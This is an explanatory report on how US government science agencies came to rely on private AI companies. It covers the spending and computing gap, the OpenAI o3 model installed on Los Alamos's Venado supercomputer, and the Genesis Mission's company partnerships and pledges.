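# How US government science agencies came to depend on private AI companies

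## How government science came to rely on private AI companies

For most of the period since 1945, the US government directed the science behind its strategic technologies, choosing the problems and paying for the research that led to nuclear weapons, spaceflight and the internet. In artificial intelligence, however, a few private firms, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, design and train the frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Government scientists mostly use what these firms sell or lend them. The firms often call themselves "labs", but "AI company" is clearer because it avoids confusion with the government's own laboratories.

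### The national laboratories

The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories. Some work across many fields, like Argonne, while others serve a single purpose, like Fermilab in Illinois, which studies particle physics. A department office oversees each laboratory, and the Office of Science oversees ten of them, according to the department's *Office of Science National Laboratories*.

The government set up Los Alamos and Oak Ridge during the Second World War to support the development of the atomic bomb, and it had trouble hiring scientists under civil service rules. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, the government got around this by having contractors run the research centres, so many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply.

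The government still owns the laboratories and hires organisations to manage them. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the government sets the research objectives and the controls on security, safety and spending, and the contractor handles daily operations. The department grades the contractor, and the grade determines its annual fee and its chance of extra years on the contract. In the National Laboratory Directors' Council's 2020 list (2021), some contractors are universities, such as Princeton at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, and others are companies formed for the job, such as Triad National Security at Los Alamos. The government itself operates only the National Energy Technology Laboratory. A Jefferson Lab briefing explains that researchers at the other 16 are not federal employees and may consult for industry or join start-ups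 that grow out of their work.

Private management of government science is therefore about eighty years old. Whatever is new about AI, it is not the presence of private organisations.

The national laboratories took up computing because of their work on nuclear weapons. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, and weapons scientists have since relied on simulation to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. These simulations divide an object into many small cells and compute, step by step, how heat, pressure and motion pass between them. Using more cells and shorter steps gives a better answer but requires a bigger computer. The laboratories bought some of the biggest computers in the world and also used them for energy and materials research. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS),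 a Washington think tank, describes their simulations of nuclear reactions and weapons effects as unmatched in scale. It also lists as an asset their decades of archived scientific data, much of it not yet ready for training a model.

### Directing research and using a product

A director sets the research goal, pays for the work and owns the result, while a user takes what a supplier has chosen to build. In the Manhattan Project, the government was almost purely a director. Universities and industrial firms did much of the work, but the government decided what they would make and kept it. An office that buys a word processor is purely a user.

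Supercomputers fall in between. The laboratories have long bought them from industry. Los Alamos took delivery of the first Cray-1 in 1976, and IBM built Oak Ridge's Summit, which opened in 2018, around 27,648 Nvidia chips. Nvidia sold the same chips to everyone else, so Oak Ridge was already just a user of the chips, though it was much closer to a director of the whole machine. It wrote the requirements, and its own scientists wrote the simulation programs, which contained the physics. It also paid for the system and owned it after delivery, so it could have kept Summit running even if IBM had lost interest in the laboratories.

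The supplier controls more of the process with a frontier model than with a supercomputer. The company decides what to train, on which data and for which customers, most of whom are not scientists. It usually keeps the finished model and licenses its use, and it can replace the model with a version that behaves differently. Its staff hold the knowledge needed to make the next one. The model also does some of the intellectual work, such as writing code or proposing an experiment, that laboratories using a supercomputer did themselves. These are differences of degree, and a contract can soften some of them, but together they move the government a long way from directing the technology towards using it.

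The government directed some of AI's early history. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* credits federal agencies with funding the first AI program in the 1950s, the first chatbot in the 1960s and early medical diagnosis systems in the 1970s, along with much of the later work on neural networks. It describes public and private research as complementary, with the public side producing new knowledge and the private side turning it into products. That account fits what happened, and it explains how a government could fund the foundations of AI and still have no leading model of its own, since the most expensive step came late and companies paid for it.

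### The money

The usual evidence for the shift is a comparison of federal and private spending on AI. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal compares roughly $3.3 billion in federal spending on nondefence AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion in US private AI investment in 2024. He links to the *Innovation Lightbulb* for his figures, but the origin of the federal figure is complicated.

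Agencies requested $3,316.1 million for fiscal 2025, according to the budget page of NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates research on computing and networks. The page lists this money as nondefence, but its chart of contributors includes the Missile Defense Agency and the Space Force. Federal Budget IQ, a budget analysis service, found $314 million for the military research agency DARPA and another $233 million for the Defense Department in the core part of the same request.

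Better figures came out in May 2026 in NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). Its tables add up to about $4.2 billion for fiscal 2025, an estimate based on the money Congress appropriated. Without DARPA and the rest of the Defense Department (listed in the supplement as the Department of War), the total is about $3.3 billion. So Segal's figure turns out to be right, more or less by accident. The private figure has changed much more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts US private AI investment at $285.9 billion in 2025, up 160% in a year.

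| What the figure counts | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Federal AI research, requested | Fiscal 2025 | $3.3 billion |
| Federal AI research, actual | Fiscal 2024 | $3.9 billion |
| Federal AI research, estimated from appropriations | Fiscal 2025 | $4.2 billion |
| The same without defence | Fiscal 2025 | $3.3 billion |
| Federal AI research, requested | Fiscal 2026 | $2.8 billion |
| Federal AI grants, contracts and similar agreements | 2024 | $5.9 billion |
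| Private financing of US AI companies | 2024 | $109 billion |
| Private financing of US AI companies | 2025 | $285.9 billion |

The fiscal 2026 figure is the president's request, and final spending may differ. The $5.9 billion comes from a separate count by Stanford HAI, which searched federal award records for AI-related work, so it covers more than research budgets.

The ratio of the private figure to the federal one is about 33 to 1 for Segal's pair and 68 to 1 for the newer pair. Neither ratio means much, because the two figures count different things. The private figure is money that investors put into AI companies through venture capital and similar deals. As a measure of research spending, it is too high in one respect, because companies may also spend the money on data centres or salespeople, or leave it in the bank for a year. It is also too low in another, because it excludes whatever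 Google spends on its own models out of advertising revenue.

About $1.3 billion of the $4.2 billion federal figure belongs to the National Institutes of Health, mostly for projects whose main subject isn't AI, such as managing large medical datasets. The Department of Energy, including its nuclear weapons arm, accounts for about $650 million. The federal figure leaves out most of the supercomputing at the department's laboratories. The department reported $772 million for large computing systems and their applications in fiscal 2025, but NITRD classes only $60 million of that as AI.

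Still, no plausible correction closes the gap. Even if only a tenth of the 2025 private financing went into research, that would be nearly $29 billion, about seven times the federal total. In 2021, a commission that Congress created urged much more public funding. According to the *Innovation Lightbulb*, the commission's target for nondefence AI research in fiscal 2025 was $16 billion.

### The computing power

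Computing is a better measure, since both sides own directly comparable machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems worldwide that ran between 2019 and 2025. Companies' share of total performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. Systems with mixed ownership make up the rest.

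| | Summit (Oak Ridge) | Colossus (xAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Leading system in | 2019 | March 2025 |
| AI chips | 27,648 | 200,000 |
| Power | 13 megawatts | 300 megawatts |
| Hardware cost | About $200 million | About $7 billion |

The public sector kept building supercomputers, but the performance of its leading systems grew 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for companies' systems, a gap that compounds to a factor of about eight over six years. By March 2025, the largest known public machine, Lawrence Livermore's El Capitan, had 22% of the performance of Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. El Capitan cost about $600 million. The hardware in Colossus cost roughly eleven times the Energy Department's AI research budget for that year.

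In June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Oak Ridge's Frontier was still the top AI supercomputer in the dataset. Some company may have had a larger one that it did not disclose. But on the public record, having the best hardware was not enough to make the national laboratory a leading AI developer, since a private company had the top model.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain. They probably missed more company systems than government ones, because governments publish more. If so, the real shift is larger than the one they measured. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, has a newer estimate based on chip purchases. By that estimate, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63%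 in early 2024. The share owned by all companies must be higher, since this estimate counts only five.

Both datasets record who owns the chips, not who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers run on chips owned by others. Agencies can also rent chips in principle, but Pilz and colleagues point out that more than a few thousand chips is already beyond most academic budgets.

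The comparison also depends on numerical precision. Training an AI model can use low-precision numbers, typically 16 bits or fewer, while much physical simulation needs 64-bit precision. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku, a government-funded science machine, perform about equally well on the standard 64-bit test, but Eagle is nearly seven times faster at 8 bits. The same computer can therefore be excellent for simulation and mediocre for AI, and the 22% figure for El Capitan, which is a 16-bit comparison, is a poor guide to its value for weapons work.

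### Weights, access and the cost of leaving

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs improve, and the number of arithmetic operations this takes is called the training compute. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without asking its maker, so controlling a model mostly means controlling its weights.

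Under hosted access, the model's weights stay on servers run by the company or a cloud provider, and scientists send questions to those servers and receive answers. This arrangement costs little to start and always offers the newest version. But the company can change the model, refuse certain requests or end the service, and an agency cannot send classified data unless the servers are cleared for it.

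An agency that runs a local copy of a model can keep its queries on its own machines, and if those machines have no outside connection, the company cannot switch the model off remotely. But the agency can get a newer, better version only if the company agrees to supply it, and the licence may still restrict how the agency uses the old one. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run, removes the need for that agreement, but the agency then depends on some company continuing to publish good models.

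Every change of supplier has a switching cost in money, time and lost work. Staff must rewrite software that calls the old model, repeat the safety and accuracy tests, obtain new security approvals and learn how the new model behaves. When switching costs keep a buyer with a supplier it would otherwise leave, the buyer is locked in.

Suppose that moving to a rival supplier would cost an agency $5 million once, and that the rival's model would be worth $2 million a year more to the agency. If the agency plans two years ahead, it stays, because it would gain only $4 million by moving. If it plans three years ahead, it would gain $6 million, so it moves. A supplier can keep a customer as long as the rival's yearly advantage is less than the switching cost divided by the number of years the customer plans ahead. That limit is $2.5 million a year for an agency planning two years ahead, and it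 is higher for shorter periods, so agencies that budget for fewer years are easier to lock in.

A party's outside option is the best it can do if a negotiation fails. An agency's might be another company's model, an open-weight model, or a public model of the kind some policy writers want the government to build. The company's outside option is its other customers. A better outside option gives a party more bargaining power, and switching costs reduce the agency's power by making every alternative more expensive.

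### Four questions for every case

The dealings between federal agencies and AI companies in 2025 and 2026 range from the installation of one company's model on a nuclear weapons laboratory's supercomputer to the forced removal of another's across the government. They can be compared by who has the capability, how the government buys it, where the experts work, and who can refuse whom.

Government and the AI companies usually each have some of the capability needed, and what matters in each case is which side has the part the other cannot replace. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who left a Berkeley laboratory's computing centre and later joined Microsoft, thinks government has lost its chance of a significant role in AI leadership. He argues that paying customers push companies harder than public researchers push a laboratory. But he still sees a role for government in high-precision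 simulation, AI for science, and work on safety and security. The companies lack the laboratories' data and weapons expertise, and the Genesis Mission, the national AI-for-science programme of November 2025, tries to bring the two sides together.

The type of agreement determines what the government can require of a company. A contract creates duties on both sides. A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of intent to cooperate, and it normally involves no purchase and obliges neither side to deliver anything. Companies also make in-kind contributions, such as free computing credits, and set the value of these themselves. Credits with a list price of $10 million may cost the company far less to provide, and may make it harder for the agency that accepts them to change providers.

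An agency needs expertise to judge what it is buying. Segal observes that the people who understand the models' strengths and weaknesses are mainly in the companies. Pilz and colleagues expect governments to find it harder to track capabilities as companies publish less. The government's main response is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, a Commerce Department unit that tests models under voluntary agreements with their makers. CAISI needs staff whom those companies also want to hire. Contractor-run laboratories have more freedom over pay than a federal office does, but Lockwood's first suggestion is that they stop trying to retain staff and plan for constant turnover.

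The bargaining power of companies and agencies shows when one refuses the other's terms. A company can decline to sell, or sell only with limits on use, and an agency can take its business elsewhere if it has a good enough alternative. The government also has powers that ordinary customers lack, such as the supply-chain risk designation, a legal finding that lets an agency bar a supplier's products from its systems on security grounds. A designation threatens the supplier's revenue and reputation, but it also deprives the agency's own staff of the product, so its strength as a threat depends on how well they could work without it.

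## OpenAI's models on a Los Alamos supercomputer

On 30 January 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement to install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons and shares Venado with the two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company would work with Microsoft to install "o1 or another o-series model". The o-series were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

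The laboratories were already OpenAI customers before the Venado agreement. Sandia gave its employees a ChatGPT-based tool for sensitive but unclassified questions in May 2024, according to Sandia National Laboratories (2025). Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by the time of the agreement, scientists across the national laboratories were using OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications, including materials design and quantum algorithms. Los Alamos planned to move Venado to a classified network, which would extend the models' use to secret work.

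Neither side gave a price, a duration or a schedule for new versions when it announced the deal. OpenAI said work on nuclear security would involve "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. The company did not say who would do the reviewing or whether it could refuse a use.

### Installing the model

Venado opened in April 2024. It has 2,560 Nvidia AI chips, just over 1% of the number in xAI's Colossus. Running a finished model takes far less computing than training one, so a machine of Venado's size can serve three laboratories.

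In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos under armed guard with locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, a newer model than o1. Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026, described the delivery in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees the weapons laboratories, published nearly the same announcement but referred only to the "latest o-series reasoning models" (NNSA, 2025).

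Published dates for the move to the classified network differ. Keating puts it in August, but it was already under way on 1 May, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025), and in late August the laboratory dated it to "earlier this year". The laboratory is better placed to know, so the move probably began in the spring. August may be when weapons researchers started using the model there.

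Researchers at the three laboratories use o3 from their desktop computers, much as anyone else uses ChatGPT. Los Alamos lists plutonium ageing and safeguards against biological threats among the subjects to be studied on Venado. Mike Lang, director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Keating that AI tools might help find a less reactive high explosive, or weapon components that are cheaper and safer to make.

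Venado also runs weapons simulations, separately from OpenAI's models. A language model like o3 can propose a material or write part of a simulation program, but someone still has to run the simulation or do the experiment to find out whether the idea works.

Venado's move to the classified network cut off other scientific projects that had been using it. According to Vox, this was a big reason for the laboratory's next two supercomputers, Mission for weapons research and Vision for more open science. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both on Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin platform, and NNSA (2026) describes Los Alamos as a partner in their design. The laboratory therefore still helps direct the development of its hardware, but it had no comparable role in designing o3, which OpenAI built for its customers in general. Aric Hagberg, who leads the laboratory's computational sciences division,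 told Keating that for the first time on a really big scale "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here".

### What a local copy changes

Whoever runs the servers for a hosted model can record every question and answer. On Venado, questions travel from a desktop computer over the laboratory's own network to chips in its machine room, and answers return the same way, without passing over the internet.

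OpenAI therefore cannot read the queries or switch the model off remotely. Its cleared researchers may learn about some of the work, but only through conversation when they advise on safety. In a dispute, OpenAI could demand that the laboratory stop using the model, but the laboratory would have to comply or a court would have to enforce the demand.

The copy also stays the same until someone replaces it. That is useful for weapons work, where a scientist may spend weeks checking how a model handles a certain kind of problem. The results still apply to the copy a month later, whereas a hosted model may have changed by then.

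Los Alamos has the weights of o3 on its own machine, but it is unclear whether its scientists may inspect the model or only ask it questions. Los Alamos and OpenAI did not address this in their announcements. Anyone who can read the files can, in principle, study the model's internal workings, copy it or train it further. A supplier can forbid these uses in the licence, or encrypt the files so that only approved software can load them.

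Retraining would appeal to the laboratory because commercial models have not been trained on the secret records of the more than 1,000 nuclear tests that the United States carried out before 1992. Keating writes that these records now serve as training data for AI, but he does not identify the model, which may be one of those that Los Alamos builds itself.

To retrain o3, the laboratory would need permission, software that fits the model's design, which OpenAI keeps private, and people who understand how the company trained it, since careless retraining can damage the model's existing skills. The retrained model would presumably be classified too, because a model can reproduce parts of its training data. OpenAI could then not take it back and build on it. A simpler method is to include the relevant documents with the question. This leaves the weights unchanged, but the model uses the documents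 only in that conversation.

### An ageing copy

In August 2026, OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available for government work through a hosted version of ChatGPT with federal security authorisation (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). Agencies with that service could use the new models without installing anything. The copy on Venado, by contrast, will not be updated until OpenAI supplies a replacement.

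It is unclear whether OpenAI has updated the models on Venado since August 2025. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), which announced a memorandum of understanding, mentioned only "advanced reasoning models" on Venado. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) used the same phrase. The new help it promised was mostly hosted access, which is no use on a machine cut off from the internet. After a year of the partnership, Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that use of the models on Venado had increased. An update could explain the increase, but so could more scientists finding out about o3.

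Control over updates gives the company bargaining power, but withholding them harms the laboratory only gradually. Suppose the newest model pulls ahead of the laboratory's copy steadily, so that the difference is worth $1 million a year to the laboratory after one year, $2 million after two years, and so on. Without updates, the laboratory loses $0.5 million in the first year, $1.5 million in the second and $2.5 million in the third. If the company hosted the model instead, ending the service would take away the model's whole value on the first day. The local copy gives the laboratory time to find another supplier, which matters because its staff quickly came to rely on the model. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it."

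### Tests before and after the agreement

OpenAI and Los Alamos had worked together before Venado, notably on whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. In July 2024 they began a project on the safe use of multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, in bioscience. Written tests of this risk check only a model's answers, but carrying out a biological procedure also takes practical skill, so the partners designed evaluations around scientists in realistic laboratory settings. OpenAI has described the purpose of these evaluations but has not given scores. The company needed the government's help on this project because Los Alamos had biological expertise that OpenAI lacked.

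On 28 February 2025, a month after the Venado agreement, about 1,500 scientists at nine national laboratories spent the day trying OpenAI's reasoning models, including o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3. They brought problems from their own fields, judged the answers and gave OpenAI structured feedback for its future systems. According to OpenAI's *The First-Ever "Scientist AI Jam Session"*, they explored more than 4,000 research questions with more than 20,000 prompts.

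These figures measure activity. OpenAI did not report how many answers were correct, how much time the scientists saved or how well they would have done without the models. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said at the event that he hoped AI would make scientists 10 or 100 times more effective in the coming years. The published figures are not evidence for or against gains of that size.

Russell Bent, an applied mathematician at Los Alamos, used the models to work on code for the flow of natural gas through pipelines and compared the results with versions he had already written. The event would have produced better evidence of where the models could be trusted if it had collected a few thousand such comparisons, all scored the same way. Another participant, quoted in Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of the day, found the models a great way to learn about a new area quickly but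 still had concerns about their reliability.

OpenAI also gained a lot from the day. Fifteen hundred days of work is about six years of one scientist's time, and the feedback came from specialists the company would struggle to hire in such numbers.

Measured results from o3 on Venado are just as hard to find. Los Alamos credits the machine with breakthroughs in materials science, disease treatment and power grid resilience, but it dates them to Venado's first year, which ended at about the time the briefcases arrived, so they can't have come from o3 on Venado. At the August 2025 launch, OpenAI's Kevin Weil predicted that AI could do in months what once took years. When Los Alamos and NNSA announced the model, neither gave a speed-up, an error rate or a specific discovery from it.

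Secrecy partly explains the lack of numbers, since scientists can't freely publish weapons research from a classified machine. Their absence is therefore only weak evidence that o3 has achieved little. The best evidence in its favour is demand, which Grider told Keating was immediately overwhelming. Scientists probably wouldn't keep returning to a tool they found useless, though they could easily misjudge how much time it saves them or miss some of its errors.

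### The security argument

CSIS argues that closer ties between AI companies and weapons laboratories could strengthen US defence. AI built into the laboratories' simulations could reveal a weakness in the nuclear stockpile before it becomes serious, and AI could also detect network intrusions as they happen. Sandia is already developing AI tools to detect threats and support decisions in nuclear command and control.

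The same ties give spies more places to break in. Classified weapons systems sit on isolated networks, which are hard but not impossible to attack. But much of the work with companies can happen outside those networks, on unclassified research computers and cloud services. An intruder who breaks into one of these to steal a company's unreleased model might also find information closely related to nuclear work. An intruder could also avoid the laboratories and attack a partner with weaker security. Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to take sensitive data from valuable targets.

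CSIS also worries about escalation. Suppose a foreign government breaks into a shared system only to copy an AI model. US officials who find the intruder close to nuclear research may think it was spying on the US nuclear arsenal, and retaliate much more harshly than they would for commercial theft. That risk may deter some governments, but if one tries anyway, a misunderstanding could be far more dangerous than the theft.

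Venado avoids some of these problems because the queries stay inside the laboratory and OpenAI delivered the weights by hand. The arrangement does create another place where o3 could be stolen. But a guarded nuclear laboratory is presumably a harder target than most places where companies keep their models, and o3 becomes less worth stealing as newer models appear.

The concerns are stronger for hosted tools and for the American Science Cloud, a proposed system for sharing scientific data among government, universities and industry. CSIS wants strict identity checks for the cloud's users and would keep the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. It also urges the government to treat AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would give them more federal help against state-backed hackers. CSIS mentions breaches at OpenAI but none through a laboratory partnership, so its warning about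 the partnerships is based on plausible routes of attack.

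## The Genesis Mission and its company partners

The Venado agreement involved one company and three laboratories. Ten months later, on 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a much broader programme to speed up American science with AI. The Energy Department runs it under the general leadership of the White House science adviser, and dozens of companies take part. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the programme's urgency and ambition with those of the Manhattan Project.

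### What the order requires

The programme is best known for aiming to make American science and engineering twice as productive and influential within ten years. The Department of Energy (2026) gives this goal in its announcements, but the order contains no such target. Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7% a year, but nobody can tell whether the programme is on course until someone fixes a starting value and a measure of scientific productivity, which has no agreed unit. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the aim as doubling "R&D output", which is easier because output can rise just from higher government spending. In October 2026 the department started an initiative in metascience, the study of how research works, to advance the doubling goal, according to its *The Energy Department is Ushering in a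 Golden Age of American Science* (2026).

Most of the order concerns the American Science and Security Platform, which the Secretary of Energy must build. This shared system would let scientists use the government's supercomputers, cloud computing, data and robotic laboratories. It must also offer AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps on their own, and foundation models for particular sciences. A foundation model for chemistry, for example, would learn from a large store of chemical data and then serve as the starting point for many narrower tasks.

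The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 problems for the programme to work on, and 90 days to identify computing resources, including any that companies could offer. It had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one problem. The order provided no money, so the work depended on what Congress had appropriated or would appropriate.

Companies can join through cooperative research agreements, under which a laboratory and an outside partner share the work, or by becoming users of a laboratory's facilities. Trump ordered strict vetting of outside users and uniform rules on data access that cover classification, privacy and export controls. He set no rules on intellectual property himself, but told the secretary to write policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialisation, and gave no deadline.

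Suppose an AI company's model proposes a new catalyst, a robot at a national laboratory makes it, and a university team shows that it works. The order does not settle which institution may patent the catalyst, or whether the company may train its next model on the measurements. The law firm Carlton Fields expects partners to negotiate ownership, data use and liability in their agreements with the government. The department will have more bargaining power if it offers every company the same terms for its data, because a company that dislikes them can only accept or stay out. If it negotiates each agreement separately, the companies with the models it most wants can hold out for better terms.

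### What each side supplies

The government's main contribution is data that nobody else has. The Department of Veterans Affairs will combine its health records with genetic data from its Million Veteran Program, and NASA will provide more than 150 petabytes from telescopes and spacecraft. The nuclear weapons laboratories have decades of records and specialised test facilities. The government also supplies particle accelerators, X-ray sources, the national laboratories' simulation programs and supercomputers, and the scientists who know how to use them.

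Companies supply frontier models, chips, cloud computing and engineers. Research teams funded by the programme get AI models and software "made available through industry partners", according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

Public data has been valuable to AI companies before. The think tank IFP points out that Brookhaven National Laboratory began the collection of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank. Google DeepMind later used it to train AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its makers a Nobel Prize. The government paid for the data and scientists everywhere benefited, but the skill of building such models grew inside the company.

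IFP also argues that general language models will not be enough for the programme's problems, many of which will need purpose-built models. The department is paying for some of these models and wants new supercomputers to train them on, so the division of labour between the department and its company partners may shift.

The department demonstrated the platform at a summit in Washington on 22 July 2026, a month before the deadline. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) describes a pre-recorded video that played after several delays and left some of the audience slightly disappointed. A scientist signs on once with an account from their own institution and opens a "Model Access Gateway" to choose among frontier models. The gateway issues a key, a code that lets the scientist's programs send questions to the chosen model. The scientist can then connect the model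 to simulation agents, laboratory datasets and tools written by the department. In materials research, a model might propose a compound, a simulation could check its stability, a robotic laboratory could make it, and the measurements could go back to the model for the next proposal.

According to the video, there would be "No waiting on procurement", which could save a small university team weeks of paperwork. If the gateway offers several companies' models through the same sign-on, a team that loses one could also switch to another the same afternoon, although it would have to repeat its tests. This would protect the programme against losing any single supplier, but not against a general rise in the companies' prices.

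In Genesis, the government both directs the research and is a customer for the frontier models that the scientists use. The White House's July list of problems names the agencies that will work on each one, but no companies. So the government is still choosing the scientific questions, paying most of the researchers and running the instruments.

### The agreements in order

On 18 December 2025, less than a month after the order, the department announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations. The list in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) includes:

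- four developers of frontier models: OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, whose models the administration later ordered out of federal agencies
- chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Cerebras
- cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave
- start-ups that use AI to run experiments, such as Periodic Labs and Radical AI
- XPRIZE, a non-profit that runs prize competitions.

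The memoranda were not service contracts, and the department announced no prices, quantities or delivery dates. It described the signatories as organisations "interested in collaborating". To qualify, an organisation had to have an active project with the department or its laboratories, or have answered a public request for information. The department said that anything produced for the programme would be "architecture-agnostic", which presumably means that it should not depend on one maker's hardware. If the department holds to that, it would help keep switching costs down.

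A memorandum can still matter to the organisation that signs it. Radical AI had no active project with the department, but it "went back and forth" over the wording so that its memorandum would reflect its speciality, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*. The memorandum probably changed little for a company like Amazon Web Services, which was already working with Idaho National Laboratory on AI tools to cut costs and shorten development times.

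In February 2026 the department set up the Genesis Mission Consortium, which gives companies a continuing role through working groups. By July its members were all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA sites, and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropies. According to IFP, the department expects members to contribute computing power, expertise, other in-kind support or AI tokens (the units of text by which companies meter the use of a model). In return, members get access to the department's data, expertise and infrastructure. Whether this exchange is fair depends on the data and ownership terms that the order left open.

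The department gave the first total for these contributions at the July summit, reporting more than $800 million in commitments. The figure combined computing credits, access to models, cloud services, expertise, research partnerships and some direct funding. Money and free software are hard to add up sensibly, and the department gave no breakdown.

On 8 October 2026 the White House announced that 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). This was three times the first total. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研*). That leaves $400 million for the other six companies.

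Nvidia and AMD, which mainly sell chips, account for more than 60% of the pledge, and the three frontier model developers account for about 20%. Adding the October and July totals might count the same credits twice, since some companies could have made commitments in both rounds.

### How much the pledge is worth

In March 2026 the department offered $293 million to research teams in the programme's main call for proposals. Companies are almost certainly not paying for most of the programme, even though their October pledge is about eight times that amount.

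The $2.4 billion is presumably the companies' own valuation, at the prices ordinary customers pay. Suppose a company gives scientists credits with a list price of $100 million. If it has idle computers, the gift might cost it only $30 million in electricity and staff. If it could have sold the same computing to someone else, it loses $100 million in sales. Credits that nobody uses cost it almost nothing. The scientists might have bought only $20 million worth with their own budgets. All three figures are reasonable estimates of how much the company gave.

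For many cloud providers in 2026, it is more realistic to assume that the pledged computing means lost sales. 凤凰网 notes that their computing was already scarce and expensive, and that it was unclear how they would reserve the promised capacity for researchers. Scarcity makes the pledge more generous, but it also gives companies a reason to serve paying customers first, and credits are of limited use to scientists if they have to wait weeks for a machine.

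The pledge total also covers more than one year. According to *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (Constantin, 2026), Nvidia will spread its $1 billion over five years, an average of $200 million a year. If the other companies did the same, the pledge would total $480 million a year. The large awards in the federal call are multiyear too, running for three years.

The biggest difference may be what the money can buy. A research team can spend a federal award on a graduate student, a new detector or a rival company's model, but it can spend credits only on the giver's products. A team that has built its software around those products may be locked in by the time the credits run out. The shared gateway reduces this risk more for models than for chips, because code tuned to one maker's chips can be hard to move to another's.

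The $293 million call is a small part of the federal contribution to the mission. In July the White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies. According to GovConWire, these include $380 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF) for 20 automated laboratory sites and more than $1.3 billion that the Defense Department expected to commit in fiscal 2027.

| Announcement | Amount | What it consists of |
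|---|---|---|
| Federal awards to develop the platform, December 2025 | $320 million | Public money |
| Federal call for research teams, March 2026 | $293 million | Public money |
| Consortium commitments, July 2026 | More than $800 million | Credits, model access, expertise and some cash |
| Federal commitments, July 2026 | More than $5 billion | Research awards, data and facilities from over 15 agencies, partly for later years |
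| Pledge by 11 companies, October 2026 | $2.4 billion | AI tools and computing credits, at least partly spread over five years |

The federal total also has weaknesses, since agencies often relabel existing programmes and Congress can refuse to fund the later years. Still, it is about twice the companies' pledge, and scientists can spend much of it freely. The government could probably replace the companies' credits with purchases if it had to, but it could not replace their models as easily, which gives the companies their bargaining power.

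### Companies in the research teams

The March call offered $500,000 to $750,000 to each small team and $6 million to $15 million over three years to each large team, according to Liu (2026) in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. The department required large teams to include a private partner and encouraged small teams to find one.

The department received more than 5,000 proposals. Darío Gil, its under secretary for science and the programme's director, told Axios that this was about two and a half times the department's previous record (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). In July the department selected 278, or about one in 18. The selections were not yet binding, since the department still had to negotiate each award and could withdraw from any of them.

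| | Institutions taking part | Awards led |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 157 | 19 |
| Universities | 142 | 168 |
| National laboratories | 16 | 87 |
| Non-profit organisations | 13 | 4 |
| Other | 14 | 0 |

Companies were the largest group, at 46% of the participating institutions, but they led only 7% of the awards. Universities and national laboratories led almost all the rest. A company that takes part without leading may supply a model or a machine, or it may be the expected buyer of whatever the team invents.

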